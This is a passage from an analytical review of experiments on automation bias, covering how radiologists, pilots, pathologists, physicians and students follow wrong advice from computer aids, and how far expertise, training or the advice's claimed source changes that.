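### The same readers with and without the program

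The original trial does not have this problem, because every reader saw every case both with and without the program. In *How to Discriminate between Computer-Aided and Computer-Hindered Decisions*, Povyakalo, Alberdi and colleagues (2013) reanalysed its data to see whether the lack of an average effect hid opposite effects on different readers and cases. Using only the readings made without the program, they measured each cancer's difficulty as the share of readers who missed it, and each reader's ability as the share of cancers the reader recalled minus the share of healthy women the reader recalled. They then used a regression model to estimate how the program changed the chance of recall for each combination of reader and cancer.

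For the 44 weaker readers, the program raised the chance of recalling the 45 easier cancers, most of which it had marked correctly, by 1.6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 0.3 to 2.8). For the six best readers, it lowered the chance of recalling the 15 harder cancers by 14.5 percentage points (3.4 to 25.7).

The small gain applies to far more decisions than the large loss. The 44 weaker readers made 44 × 45 = 1,980 decisions about easier cancers, so a gain of 1.6 percentage points is about 32 extra correct recalls. The six best readers made 6 × 15 = 90 decisions about harder cancers, so a loss of 14.5 points is about 13 fewer correct recalls. Either effect would barely show in an average over all readers and cancers.

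The loss among the best readers is the less certain of the two findings. Povyakalo and colleagues chose the dividing lines between readers and between cancers after looking at the data, and they describe their analysis as exploratory. They also picked out the best readers by their scores without the program, so some of those readers had probably been lucky and would have done worse in any other session, with or without the program. Povyakalo and colleagues doubt that this affected the result much, because readers' ability scores were not significantly correlated with the share of cancers they recalled without the program. But the correlation was close to significance (p = 0.08), and with only six readers, a little luck could affect the result.

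### Why a blank image misleads

The readers in the 2004 experiment had good reason to find an image without marks reassuring. In each set of 60 cases in the earlier trial, only one or two cases with cancer had no marks, compared with six to eleven healthy cases. Between one in twelve and one in four of the cases without marks therefore had cancer, compared with a third of all cases in the trial. Because the program marked so many healthy areas, a reader could learn more from the absence of marks than from their presence.

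In the new set, 9 of the 27 unmarked cases had cancer, or one in three. Alberdi and colleagues did not tell the readers that the program would miss more cancers than before. Of the ten readers who returned a questionnaire, four thought the program had missed the same proportion as in the trial. Five found its marks more useful than before because there were fewer distracting ones.

In their 2009 paper, Alberdi and colleagues describe three ways the reassurance of a missing mark can lead a reader to miss a problem. The reader may cut the search short. Or the reader may find a suspicious area, see that the program has not marked it, and decide that it must be harmless, although the program was never meant to judge what an area was. Finally, a reader who expects the program to mark real cancers may demand stronger signs before recalling a patient when there is no mark.

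Only the first of these is a failure to look. In the second and third, the reader sees the abnormality but gives it too little weight. We can't distinguish these errors from the recall decision, because a reader who overlooked a tumour and one who saw it and dismissed it both send the woman home. Skitka's experiment was less ambiguous because a gauge in its red zone needs no interpretation.

Some evidence suggests that readers used missing marks to settle doubts. Alberdi and colleagues examined the original trial for their 2004 paper and found that readers changed their decision about the same case between the two sessions 28% of the time. When readers were unsure about a healthy woman in the session without the program, they tended to move closer to the correct decision with it, but they showed no such tendency for women with cancer. This pattern would appear if readers dismissed doubtful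 areas because the program had not marked them, which is usually right in a healthy woman but dangerous in one with cancer. However, readers also change their minds between sessions for other reasons, and Alberdi and colleagues could not rule out chance.

The 2009 paper argues that complacency can't explain the mammography results, partly because the effects could occur among readers who said they distrusted the program. The evidence doesn't support a conclusion that strong. Readers who report distrust in a questionnaire may still not search every film completely, and the 2004 paper had considered it likely that some readers paid less attention to unmarked films.

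Lyell, Coiera and Magrabi recorded how long people viewed information during electronic prescribing, and found that they checked prescriptions less with decision support than without it. When the support was wrong, people who checked less made more prescribing errors. In the earlier experiment, *Automation bias in electronic prescribing*, interruptions had made no detectable difference to missed dangers. People can evidently check less even without Parasuraman and Manzey's competing tasks, so inattention may still cause many omission errors when those tasks are absent. However, people who checked less may also have known less about the drugs, which would have led to more errors anyway.

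## When the aid recommends the wrong action

A flight crew that suspects an engine fire works through a checklist before shutting the engine down. *Electronic Checklists* (Mosier, Palmer and Degani, 1992) compared crews in a simulator who used a paper checklist for an engine shutdown with crews who used one of two electronic checklists. An electronic checklist can itself show the state of the aircraft, so a crew can rely on it without reading the engine instruments. According to later accounts, 75% of crews with an automatic checklist wrongly shut down an engine, compared with 25% of crews with paper. If paper serves as the unaided baseline, the excess error is 50 percentage points.

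Those accounts differ on what the crews did wrong. Jovchevski and colleagues write that pilots followed faulty advice to shut down the engine that was not on fire, while Aviation Today reports only that they shut down an engine. Skitka, who modelled a later experiment on the same incident, describes a choice between two engines, which fits Jovchevski and colleagues' account. None of the three sources gives the number of crews. The groups could have been as small as four crews each, in which case 75% and 25% would mean three crews against one, a difference that could easily be chance. The study is therefore weak evidence for an effect as large as 50 percentage points.

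Mosier and colleagues concluded that automatic checklists discourage crews from gathering information, and that carrying out the steps from memory does too. A well-practised routine may therefore replace checking much as a machine does. But a crew could also gather all the information and still shut down the wrong engine, either by misreading the instruments or by trusting the checklist over them.

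### Three explanations

In weak automation bias, a person makes a commission error because they never check the evidence. In strong automation bias, they see that the evidence contradicts the aid but give the aid more weight. A person may also check the evidence without taking in what it shows, like someone who glances at a clock and a moment later cannot tell you the time. This is neither weak nor strong bias, because the person has consulted the evidence but does not know that it contradicts the aid.

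The three explanations lead to different predictions:

| Explanation | Does the person open the contrary evidence? | Can they report it afterwards? | What if the evidence is in plain view? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not looking | No, or only part of it | No | Most errors disappear |
| Discounting | Yes | Yes | Errors continue |
| Looking without seeing | Yes | No, or wrongly | Errors continue unless the person has to state what the evidence shows |

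Jovchevski and colleagues mention a possible case of discounting from the 2003 Iraq war. Operators of the US Army's Patriot missile system shot down a British and an American aircraft, killing three aircrew, after the system classified the aircraft as threats. The operators had already noticed that some of the system's displays were wrong. That gave them a reason to doubt the system, but it wasn't evidence that these two aircraft were friendly.

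### Wrong directives in the simulator

The aid in Skitka's simulator experiment gave six wrong directives, in addition to leaving six events unannounced. For example, when three gauges went red together, the directive could be to press a button other than reset, the correct one. Students followed an average of 3.92 of the six wrong directives, or 65%. Of the 39 students in the analysis, nine followed all six, nine followed five, and only one followed none.

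The students knew that the gauges and map were always accurate, and they underestimated the accuracy of both the aid's announcements and its directives. On average they thought that 82% of the directives were correct, when 94% were. A student who noticed that the aid disagreed with the gauges or map therefore had no good reason to side with the aid. The increase in errors over working unaided is probably not far below the 65% follow rate, because few unaided students would have happened to press the particular wrong button that the aid recommended.

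Students who agreed more strongly that the aid let them off-load responsibility followed more of its wrong directives. The correlation was 0.66, compared with 0.44 for missed events. This is consistent with students not looking at the gauges but, like the link with missed events, it may only reflect students describing afterwards what they had done. The experiment didn't record where students looked, so it can't show whether they ignored the gauges or read them and obeyed the aid anyway.

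### Both sources in plain view

Skitka designed three further studies to test whether people fail to look at the gauges or look at them and discount them. In each one, students read about an emergency in which a computer and a set of gauges disagreed, and the researchers told them how reliable each source was. If people discount the gauges, they should still side with the computer when they see both. If they only fail to look, that preference should disappear.

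In the airplane study, 70 students imagined flying a twin-engine airliner. In the scenario, they hear a bang, smell smoke and find the aircraft hard to handle. The computer reports a fire in engine 1 and recommends turning it off, but the gauges show that engine 1 is normal and engine 2 is failing. After answering questions to confirm they understood both recommendations, the students chose which engine to turn off 18 times. The computer and the gauges were each described as 90%, 80% or 50% reliable, and the nearest airport was either close or far away.

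Skitka scored each choice +1 if the student followed the computer and −1 if the student followed the gauges. The average was 0.01, so students followed the computer in 50.5% of their choices. When one source was more reliable, the great majority of students followed it, whether it was the computer or the gauges and regardless of how far away the airport was. When the two were equally reliable, students followed the computer slightly more often, but the difference was not significant.

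Individual scores clustered around −0.33 and +0.33. Skitka took this to mean that some students systematically preferred the gauges and others the computer. However, students who differed only in how they broke ties would produce the same pattern. The two sources were equally reliable in 6 of the 18 choices, the computer was more reliable in 6, and the gauges were more reliable in 6. A student who always chose the more reliable source, and always chose the computer in a tie, would score:

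(6 − 6 + 6) / 18 = +0.33

A student who always chose the gauges in a tie would score −0.33. Neither student would ever have followed the computer against better evidence.

In the simulator, the aid always told students to do something, while the gauges usually implied that they should do nothing or something else. The students may have followed the aid because they preferred acting to not acting, rather than because they preferred the computer. The airplane study left this question open because both sources recommended a shutdown, so Skitka varied which source recommended action in the other two studies.

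In the car study, 69 students imagined driving home late in the evening. For half of them, the car's computer warned that the engine was overheating and told them to stop, while the gauges were normal. For the other half, the gauges showed the engine overheating, while the computer reported no problem. The average score was again close to zero (−0.01). Students were more likely to follow a source when it was more reliable.

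But the students also tended to follow whichever source implied they should stop. Skitka found that this tendency was strongest when the two sources were equally reliable, but it also appeared in five of the six combinations in which one was more reliable. The students showed it when they imagined being in a safe neighbourhood, but not when they imagined being in a dangerous one, where stopping had its own risks.

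In the nuclear study, 61 students imagined supervising a reactor. Either the computer recommended an emergency shutdown while the gauges showed nothing wrong, or the gauges showed overheating while the computer reported no fault. Each source was 90% or 80% reliable. The overall average was 0.04, so once more the students had no general preference for the computer. The averages for the two groups were 0.36 when the computer recommended the shutdown and −0.38 when the gauges implied it. Converted into the share of choices in which students shut the reactor down, these are:

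Computer recommended the shutdown: (1 + 0.36) / 2 = 68%

Gauges implied the shutdown: (1 + 0.38) / 2 = 69%

The students were about equally willing to shut down the reactor whether the warning came from the computer or from the gauges.

Skitka describes this as a bias towards action, but some of it was reasonable. Suppose that a source with 80% reliability reports overheating and a source with 90% reliability reports no fault. If a fault was as likely as not beforehand, and the two sources make mistakes independently, the chance that the core really is overheating is:

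(0.8 × 0.1) / (0.8 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 0.9) = 0.08 / 0.26 ≈ 31%

A supervisor could sensibly cut off electricity for a few hours to avoid a 31% chance of a reactor accident. As this reasoning predicts, students leaned more strongly towards a shutdown when researchers told them that an overheated core could release radioactivity. But they still leaned somewhat towards it when there was no danger to health, which makes the case for a shutdown weaker.

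A preference for action could explain why students followed some of the wrong directives in the simulator. It could also explain why a pilot would shut down an engine after a false fire warning, but not why a crew would shut down one engine instead of another.

In all three studies, students who had the gauges in front of them showed no general preference for the computer. Skitka concluded that people make commission errors because they don't seek out other evidence before acting, which the NASA report calls "short-circuited analysis". The results are good evidence against discounting as a general habit, but they come from students making hypothetical choices, with no other tasks to attend to and no consequences for a wrong answer. The researchers also stated both reliabilities before every choice, which encouraged the students to compare figures that a pilot rarely has.

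Even when the average is near zero, a minority can also be discounting the gauges. Jovchevski and colleagues cite earlier work by Skitka in which people who believed that computers make better decisions were much more likely to follow a computer against contradictory evidence, which was easy to find. In a later study, the link between this belief and commission errors was fairly weak. Skitka and co-authors argued that belief in the computer's authority matters less when evidence is harder to obtain, because finding it then depends more on people's attention and effort.

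The scenario studies are also limited because the researchers checked that the students had understood what the gauges showed before letting them make any choices. This ruled out both failing to look at the gauges and looking without taking in the readings, so the studies can't show which of the two causes commission errors.

### Checking everything and still following

To distinguish between them, an experimenter has to know what information each person looked at before acting. In *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids*, Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch (2012) had 56 engineering students supervise a simulated life-support system in a space capsule. When something failed, a warning came on, and the student had to identify the cause and order the right repair. The computer hid tank levels, flow readings and graphs until the student clicked on them, and it logged every click.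 Meanwhile, the student had to record the carbon dioxide level every minute and click on an icon whenever it appeared.

Three groups of 14 students had an aid that diagnosed each fault, and a fourth group of 14 had none. The three aids differed in how much of the repair they handled. All the students had passed a test on the faults after a long training session, and the researchers had warned those with an aid to check its diagnosis before ordering a repair. In the experiment, the aid correctly diagnosed 18 faults in a row and then misdiagnosed the next one.

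Eighteen of the 42 students with an aid followed the wrong diagnosis. In the group without an aid, one of the 14 students misdiagnosed the same fault. The excess error is:

18/42 − 1/14 = 42.9% − 7.1% ≈ 36 points

The three aids did not differ significantly in how many students they misled.

Not looking cannot be the whole explanation, because 11 of these 18 students had opened every reading they needed to see that the diagnosis was wrong. The other seven had left important readings unopened. The students as a whole had also kept checking during the long run of correct diagnoses, when they opened an average of 93.5% of the necessary readings.

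The log also showed that students who caught the wrong diagnosis spent longer on each reading than they had when the aid was right, while those who followed it spent no longer than usual. A student who had noticed the contradiction would probably have paused over it, so Manzey and colleagues suspected that the students who followed the aid had looked at the readings without taking them in. They compare this to inattentional blindness, in which people fail to notice something they are looking at because their attention is elsewhere. But the timing alone could not confirm this, since a student who trusted the aid greatly might have noticed an odd reading and dismissed it at once.

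In a second experiment, Manzey and colleagues had 88 engineering students supervise the same system with the most automated of the three aids. As soon as a student had accepted or rejected a wrong diagnosis, the researchers stopped the simulation and asked what the aid had diagnosed, which readings the student had checked, and how the critical readings related to each other.

Eleven students followed the aid's wrong diagnosis. Six had not opened all the necessary readings. The other five had, but four of them could not correctly report what they had seen. Three said the nitrogen flow had been normal, as it would have been if the aid were right, when it had been much lower. The fourth could not recall how two critical readings compared. Only one of the 11 knew that the evidence contradicted the aid, and this student could give no clear reason for following it.

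Of the 77 students who had rejected the wrong diagnosis, 73 could recall every necessary reading they had checked, so the questions were not too hard for people who had paid attention.

These answers still depend on memory. A student might have read the low nitrogen flow correctly, discounted it, and moments later misremembered it as normal because a normal flow fitted the repair just ordered. Questioning the students immediately makes this less likely but does not rule it out.

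Failure to check the aid's diagnosis seems to have mattered more in two earlier experiments with the same kind of life-support task, in which 21% and 75% of participants followed a wrong diagnosis. Manzey and colleagues report that participants who made the error had tended to rely on the aid without checking it properly. Only a minority of the participants who had checked everything followed the wrong diagnosis.

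Manzey and colleagues describe an experiment by Sarter and Schroeder in which pilots dealt with ice forming on the aircraft. When an aid gave inaccurate information, pilots made worse decisions than they did without it, mainly because they followed its recommendation although it contradicted what they could feel in the aircraft's movement. A failure to look for evidence doesn't explain this well, because pilots feel the aircraft move whether or not they check their displays. They must have either discounted what they felt or failed to register it.

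### Pilots who remembered evidence that was not there

Aviation Today describes simulated flights from Los Angeles to San Francisco in which the cockpit's alerting system falsely announced an engine fire. During the pilots' preparation, the researchers had reminded them that five other indicators would help them confirm a fire. Nearly all the pilots shut down an engine. Yet in a questionnaire afterwards, the same pilots said that the message alone was not enough to diagnose a fire, and that without other signs, leaving the engine running would be safer.

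The pilots may have been able to hold this view after shutting down the engine because they misremembered the evidence for a fire. Mosier (2009), in *Searching for coherence in a correspondence world*, reports that pilots in two such experiments recalled several indicators confirming the fire, none of which had been present, and used them to justify the shutdown. Mosier calls this "phantom memory" and attributes it to people's tendency to see what they expect to see.

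The false memories could have arisen in two ways. A pilot might have glanced at the indicators and, expecting a fire, seen signs of one. That would resemble what happened to the three students who looked at the nitrogen flow and reported it as normal. Or the pilot might have shut down the engine without checking anything and later remembered a check, because a careful pilot would have made one. Only a record of where the pilots looked before acting could distinguish the two explanations.

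Discounting fits these memories less well. A pilot who had knowingly overruled normal readings should have remembered a conflict rather than a confirmation, unless the need to justify the shutdown later changed the memory. Whatever their cause, such memories can mislead anyone who investigates commission errors through interviews. If asked whether other indicators had confirmed the fire, many of these pilots would sincerely have said yes.

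### How many errors each explanation covers

Of these experiments, only the two by Manzey and colleagues provide enough detail to divide the errors among the three explanations:

| What the person did | First experiment | Second experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Left some necessary evidence unopened (not looking) | 7 of 18 (39%) | 6 of 11 (55%) |
| Opened all of it but could not report it correctly (looking without seeing) | 11 of 18 (61%), including any discounting | 4 of 11 (36%) |
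| Opened all of it and knew that it contradicted the aid (discounting) | Not measured separately | 1 of 11 (9%) |

Across both experiments, students who had not checked fully made 13 of the 29 errors (45%), and those who had checked fully made the other 16 (55%). The boundary between the two groups is not sharp, because a student who opened only three of four necessary readings counts as not having checked fully but may also have failed to notice a contradiction in one of those three.

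The share for discounting is especially uncertain because it is based on one student. The 95% confidence interval for 1 out of 11 runs from less than 1% to about 41%, so discounting could be rare or could account for a substantial minority of such errors.

The shares also depend on the task. Manzey and colleagues had trained their students to check each diagnosis and warned them that the aid could be wrong. With less training or more competing work, more people would probably skip the check, so a larger share of the errors would come from not looking.

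Participants had little opportunity for discounting, however, because the readings plainly contradicted the wrong diagnosis. Ambiguous evidence, such as a faint shadow on an X-ray, is easier to dismiss. Berger and colleagues estimate that one in five people gave up a correct first answer after seeing wrong advice. These people had already examined the case, so not looking can't fully explain their errors. Some may have been unsure of their first answer and had good reason to give weight to a second opinion, but discounting probably accounts for more than one error in eleven in tasks like these.

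## Whether expertise and training protect people

Some of the students in Manzey and colleagues' experiments followed a wrong diagnosis from the automated adviser even after training and a warning. But these students were beginners, and a radiologist with fifteen years of practice might see at once that a suggestion is wrong.

Experienced people make fewer errors with a faulty aid partly because they make fewer errors without one. Suppose a new pharmacist wrongly refuses a safe drug 50% of the time alone and 70% of the time after a false alert, while an experienced one refuses it 20% of the time alone and 40% after the alert. The experienced pharmacist makes fewer errors, but the alert adds 20 percentage points to both error rates. Experience protects people against the aid only if it makes this increase smaller, so experimenters also need to measure each group's error rate without the aid.

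### Radiologists at three levels of experience

The best-known experiment on this question, the mammography study with deliberately wrong ratings, has no such baseline. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues had 27 radiologists rate 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard set of categories that helps doctors decide what to do next. Beside each image was a category that an AI system had supposedly suggested. The system did not exist, and the researchers had chosen the suggestions. The first ten were all correct, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust the system. Of the remaining 40, 12 were wrong.

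*AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023), a press release from RSNA, the journal's publisher, gives the size of each group. The very experienced readers averaged more than 15 years of practice.

| Readers | Number | Correct ratings with a correct suggestion | Correct ratings with a wrong suggestion | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 11 | 79.7% | 19.8% | 59.9 |
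| Moderately experienced | 11 | 81.3% | 24.8% | 56.5 |
| Very experienced | 5 | 82.3% | 45.5% | 36.8 |

Even the very experienced readers got more than half of the ratings wrong after a wrong suggestion, which Dratsch called surprising. But the gap includes the help that correct suggestions gave. The excess error for each group would be its unaided accuracy on the 12 mammograms minus its accuracy with the wrong suggestions:

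Inexperienced: unaided accuracy − 19.8

Very experienced: unaided accuracy − 45.5

Wrong suggestions harmed the very experienced readers less than the inexperienced ones only if the very experienced readers would have scored less than 25.7 points higher when working alone. If the very experienced readers would have rated 75% of these mammograms correctly on their own and the inexperienced readers 45%, the wrong suggestions added 29.5 points of error for the very experienced readers and 25.2 for the inexperienced ones. The two groups' similar scores with correct suggestions don't rule this out, because those suggestions may have raised the inexperienced readers to the level of the very experienced ones.

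Experience probably did give some protection, because a difference of 25.7 points in unaided skill would be large. Dratsch and colleagues also found that less experienced readers were more strongly biased by suggestions that were too high. The average bias score was 4.0 for inexperienced readers, 2.4 for moderately experienced ones and 1.2 for very experienced ones. Lack of skill alone explains this less easily than it explains the 25.7-point difference, since unskilled readers working alone would probably rate some images too high and others too low.

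The size of the protection is still unknown, and the estimate for the veterans is based on five people. *Augmentation or erosion?* adds that a system that gets 12 of 40 images wrong is far worse than those in clinical use, and that the ratings had no consequences for patients.

### The same readers with and without an aid

In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms*, Kim, Schramm and colleagues (2025) measured how well radiologists performed without AI, a baseline that the mammography experiment lacks. Nine radiologists looked for aneurysms, which are artery bulges that can burst, on 20 scans of the brain's blood vessels. Three were residents with at most a year's experience in neuroradiology, three were certified radiologists, and three were certified neuroradiologists. Each read every scan once alone and once with a commercial AI program, on average 45 days apart.

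On ten of the scans, the program had marked a harmless vessel as an aneurysm. Three readers judging ten false marks gives 30 judgments per group:

| Readers | Certain there was no aneurysm: alone | With the program | Recommended a follow-up: alone | With the program | Change in follow-ups, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 19 | 7 | 10 | 22 | +40 |
| Moderately experienced | 18 | 14 | 11 | 12 | +3 |
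| Very experienced | 19 | 19 | 11 | 9 | −7 |

None of these vessels had an aneurysm, so every follow-up was unnecessary, and the last column is the excess error. Working alone, the three groups judged these vessels almost equally well, so differences in skill at the task can't explain why only the beginners changed so much.

The program also helped the beginners most. It raised the share of real aneurysms they found from 69% to 100%, while the very experienced readers already found 94% without it. Not all of the beginners' new doubts amounted to a wrong diagnosis. Their specificity, roughly the share of healthy patients they correctly cleared, fell from 0.81 to 0.66, but the drop was not statistically significant.

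With three readers in each group, one unusually stubborn or suggestible person could change the result. Some of the more experienced readers said that in practice they might recommend a follow-up scan for a marked vessel even if they thought an aneurysm unlikely, because they feared legal trouble. The patient would then have an unnecessary scan even though the reader's expertise had prevented a misjudgment.

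Kim and colleagues did not test what happens when the program misses an aneurysm, and many of their readers assumed that its makers had designed it to miss very little. Qualified readers may be more vulnerable to such misses. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an eye-tracking experiment in which ten breast-screening readers from Britain's National Health Service read 60 examinations with and without AI prompts. On the cancers that the AI missed, their median sensitivity was 71% alone and 39% with the AI. The experiment was small and deliberately included many AI errors, but the result fits Povyakalo and colleagues' finding that a detection program hindered the best readers on the hardest cancers.

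Most other comparisons of junior and senior staff find that the seniors do better. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a 2026 review of medical education, reports that non-specialists and junior trainees agree with wrong AI outputs more often. It also describes a simulated diagnostic study of 223 health professionals, who were significantly less accurate with wrong AI support than with no AI support.

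*The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* (2026) compared junior and senior radiology residents on written cases of possible breast cancer. The senior residents' odds of going along with a misleading estimate were 0.09 times those of the junior residents. If half of the junior residents had gone along with one, for example, only about 8% of the senior residents would have. An effect that strong from just 20 residents needs confirmation in a larger group.

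The difference was much smaller in *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, in which 54 student radiographers and 40 qualified ones judged X-rays of the arm and hand. They answered alone, then saw a heatmap of the areas that had influenced the AI, and then its verdict. When the AI was wrong, the students' accuracy fell 9.6 points, from 59.0% to 49.4%, and the radiographers' fell 4.3 points, from 68.6% to 64.3%.

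Those figures are averages over examinations. If we count individual answers instead, the students' accuracy fell by about 6 percentage points, from 81 correct out of 146 to 26 out of 53, and the radiographers' fell by about 4, from 66 out of 109 to 22 out of 39. The two falls hardly differ.

Both falls in accuracy may also understate the harm. The first answers were about single images, while the last were about whole examinations of two or more images. Without the AI, that extra evidence might have made participants more accurate.

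Students said more often than radiographers that the AI's verdict had changed their minds (33% against 19%). But when the AI was right, students improved no more than radiographers did (13.0 points against 14.7). If the figures are reliable, the students changed their answers more readily but were no better at telling good advice from bad.

### How pathologists weighed the AI's estimate

Rosbach and colleagues' pathology experiment shows in more detail how experienced people combine an aid's output with their own judgment. The 28 participants estimated the share of tumour cells in an image as a percentage, so they could move part of the way towards the AI instead of simply accepting or rejecting its answer. The weight a person gives to advice is:

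weight = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

If a pathologist first estimates 20%, sees an AI estimate of 40% and settles on 30%, they have moved 10 of the 20 percentage points toward the AI's estimate, so they have given the advice a weight of 0.5. Rosbach and colleagues found an average weight of 0.51, using a version of this measure that always lies between 0 and 1.

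They describe this as anchoring, the tendency to stay too close to a number one has been shown. Anchoring can cause an error even in someone who examines the image and doubts the AI. Laboratories need at least 25% tumour cells for a common method of DNA sequencing, so Rosbach and colleagues counted an estimate as right if it fell on the correct side of 25%. If the true share is 20%, the pathologist in the example has moved only halfway towards the AI's estimate, but the new estimate is above 25% and counts as wrong.

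In 38 of the 560 assessments, a pathologist changed a right answer to a wrong one after seeing a wrong AI estimate, while in 29 a correct estimate led a pathologist to change a wrong answer to a right one. Although harmful changes outnumbered helpful ones, the pathologists' estimates were closer to the truth on average with the AI. This is possible because estimates can become more accurate overall and still fall on the wrong side of a threshold more often.

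Some of these changes probably had nothing to do with the AI, since people sometimes give different answers when they assess the same image twice. Rosbach and colleagues also used regression to predict the pathologists' final estimates from their first estimates (weight 0.55) and the AI's estimates (weight 0.44). The AI's weight could have been positive even if the pathologists had ignored the AI, because a second look at the image and the AI's analysis both carry information about the true share. Rosbach and colleagues acknowledge that such weights are hard to interpret when a person and an adviser draw on the same information.

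This problem is less likely to affect the comparison between hurried and unhurried estimates. The pathologists had only ten seconds for half of the images. For those images, the AI's weight was 0.48 and the weight of the pathologist's own first estimate was 0.50. For the others, the weights were 0.41 and 0.57. Time pressure did not increase the number of right answers that became wrong, which was 19 in each condition. The hurried errors were 27.8 points from the truth on average, compared with 19.4 for the unhurried ones, but with so few cases and a wide spread, that difference could easily be chance.

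More experienced pathologists relied on the AI less. Rosbach and colleagues sorted them into four bands, from under five years of practice to over fifteen, and reliance fell by 0.06 with each band. Between the lowest and the highest band, that makes:

3 × 0.06 = 0.18

This is a substantial difference on a scale from 0 to 1, though only two people were in the lowest band. But the measure combines responses to good and bad advice. A pathologist who gives every AI estimate less weight is safer when the AI is wrong but gains less when it is right. Such caution is useful with this AI, which was highly accurate on only about half of the images, but it doesn't require the pathologist to recognise which estimates are wrong.

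### Physicians trained to use AI

Training in the use of AI is meant to teach that kind of recognition. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, Qazi and colleagues tested 44 physicians in Pakistan in summer 2025. All had completed 20 hours of training on what language models can do, how to prompt them and how to evaluate their output critically.

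Each physician had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases. They could consult recommendations from GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, as well as conventional medical resources. Half the physicians received the recommendations unchanged. For the other half, the researchers had planted errors in the recommendations for three of the six cases. Three physicians who did not know which group each participant was in then scored the answers for the diagnoses considered, the evidence for and against them, and the proposed next steps.

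Physicians whose advice contained planted errors scored 73.3% on average, while those given error-free advice scored 84.9%. After adjustment, the difference was 14.0 points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). For the first-choice diagnosis alone, it was 18.3 points.

These averages cover all six cases, although only three contained errors. If the errors had no effect on the other three, the difference on the flawed cases was twice as large:

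14.0 × 6 / 3 = 28 points

Nor did everyone use the advice. NEJM Clinician, a digest of medical research, reports that about 70% of participants in both groups consulted ChatGPT. If the errors harmed only those who consulted it, the effect on them was larger still:

28 / 0.7 = 40 points

Both calculations rest on assumptions that the trial did not test, but they show how a small average effect can hide a large effect on people who read a wrong answer.

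Not all of the 14-point difference is excess error, because the comparison is again between wrong and correct advice. But correct advice may have helped the control group only a little. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an earlier trial in which physicians with access to GPT-4 scored 76%, against 74% for physicians without it. If correct advice helped as little here, most of the 14 points would be harm. However, the earlier physicians had to query the model themselves, while Qazi and colleagues' participants received finished recommendations, which may have been more useful.

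The trial shows that physicians were still susceptible to automation bias after 20 hours of training. *Augmentation or erosion?* points out that the trial can't show whether the training helped, because it had no untrained group. Untrained physicians might have lost the same number of points, or many more.

Training may give only limited help. Physicians can learn in a course that language models make plausible mistakes, but to find which of six recommendations contains one, they still have to know the medicine or look it up. Qazi and colleagues' participants had the resources to do this, but the training did not lead all of them to use those resources well enough. A later trial, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, therefore tested a prompt at the moment of decision with 72 trained physicians.

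### Whether bad advice from a machine is special

Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu (2026) object that false information misleads people regardless of its source. If they are right, a trial that gives false statements to one group of physicians and true ones to another measures how physicians handle bad information in general rather than automation bias in particular. A mistaken colleague or textbook might have lowered their scores just as much.

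The objection that a colleague could have caused the same mistake doesn't reduce the harm to a patient with the wrong diagnosis, but it does matter for the explanation. Correcting the belief that computers are objective should help if that belief is what misleads people, but it probably won't if they take a colleague's advice in the same way.

In *Do as AI say*, Gaube, Suresh and colleagues (2021) tested how doctors respond to identical advice when only its supposed source changes. The participants were 138 radiologists and 127 physicians in internal or emergency medicine, who read chest X-rays less often than radiologists and have less training in it. Each participant diagnosed eight patients from an X-ray, a short history and a piece of advice. Human experts had written all the advice, which was accurate for six patients and inaccurate for two. Half of the participants believed the advice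 came from an AI system, and the others believed it came from an experienced radiologist.

The supposed source of the advice made no significant difference to the accuracy of the radiologists' diagnoses, whether the advice was right or wrong. They rated the advice as lower in quality when they thought it came from an AI but followed it to about the same extent, so their ratings were a poor guide to how much they relied on it.

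The experiment also bears on expertise. Among the radiologists, 27.5% gave the wrong diagnosis both times they received inaccurate advice, and 28.3% were right both times. The remaining 44.2% must have been wrong once. Among the other physicians, the corresponding shares were 41.7%, 17.3% and 41.0%. From these we can work out how often each group was wrong after inaccurate advice:

Radiologists: 27.5 + 44.2 / 2 ≈ 50%

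Other physicians: 41.7 + 41.0 / 2 ≈ 62%

The radiologists did better, but the quality of the advice affected them just as much. Their accuracy was about 40 points higher with accurate advice than with inaccurate advice, compared with about 38 points for the other physicians. In this experiment, the radiologists seem to have made fewer errors because they were better at reading X-rays, not because bad advice affected them less. We can't be certain without an unaided group, because good advice could have helped one group more while bad advice hurt the other more.

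The finding that the source made no difference is also imprecise. For the non-specialists, the estimated effect of the label came fairly close to significance (p = 0.08), and the 95% confidence interval extends to an odds ratio of about 1.9, so the study could have missed a moderate difference between human and machine advice. The human adviser was also described as an experienced radiologist, whose word carries authority. A label such as "medical student" might have made people more sceptical.

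Later work with labels has not settled the matter. *Non-task expert physicians benefit from correct explainable AI advice when reviewing X-rays* (2023) used the same materials but gave only correct advice. This time, physicians were more accurate when they believed the advice came from an AI. If the label makes people follow correct advice more often, it might also make them follow wrong advice more often, but the experiment could not test that. The two results may differ because participants in the 2021 experiment also saw the supposed AI make mistakes, and people tend to forgive a machine's mistakes less readily than a person's.

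*Influence of believed AI involvement on the perception of digital medical advice* (2024) found that participants rated identical medical advice as slightly less reliable and less empathic when they believed an AI had written it or helped to write it. But these ratings are opinions about advice, and Gaube and colleagues' radiologists followed the AI despite holding a similar opinion.

Comparisons across studies weakly suggest that advice has more influence when it comes from a machine. Rosbach and colleagues cite research in which people moved their answers about 30% of the way towards another person's advice, and other research in which they moved about 45% of the way towards an algorithm's. The tasks and participants differed, so the source of the advice may not explain the difference.

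Zwaan and colleagues' objection has reasonable support for wrong recommendations, because the one label experiment here that included them found no detectable difference between advice labelled as human and advice labelled as machine. An AI may still do more damage than a colleague in practice. Gaube and colleagues note that physicians usually look at a case themselves before consulting a colleague, whereas software can present its answer before they begin. Software can also give advice on every patient, while physicians ask a colleague about only a few. Label experiments hold these differences in timing and frequency constant to isolate the effect of the source.

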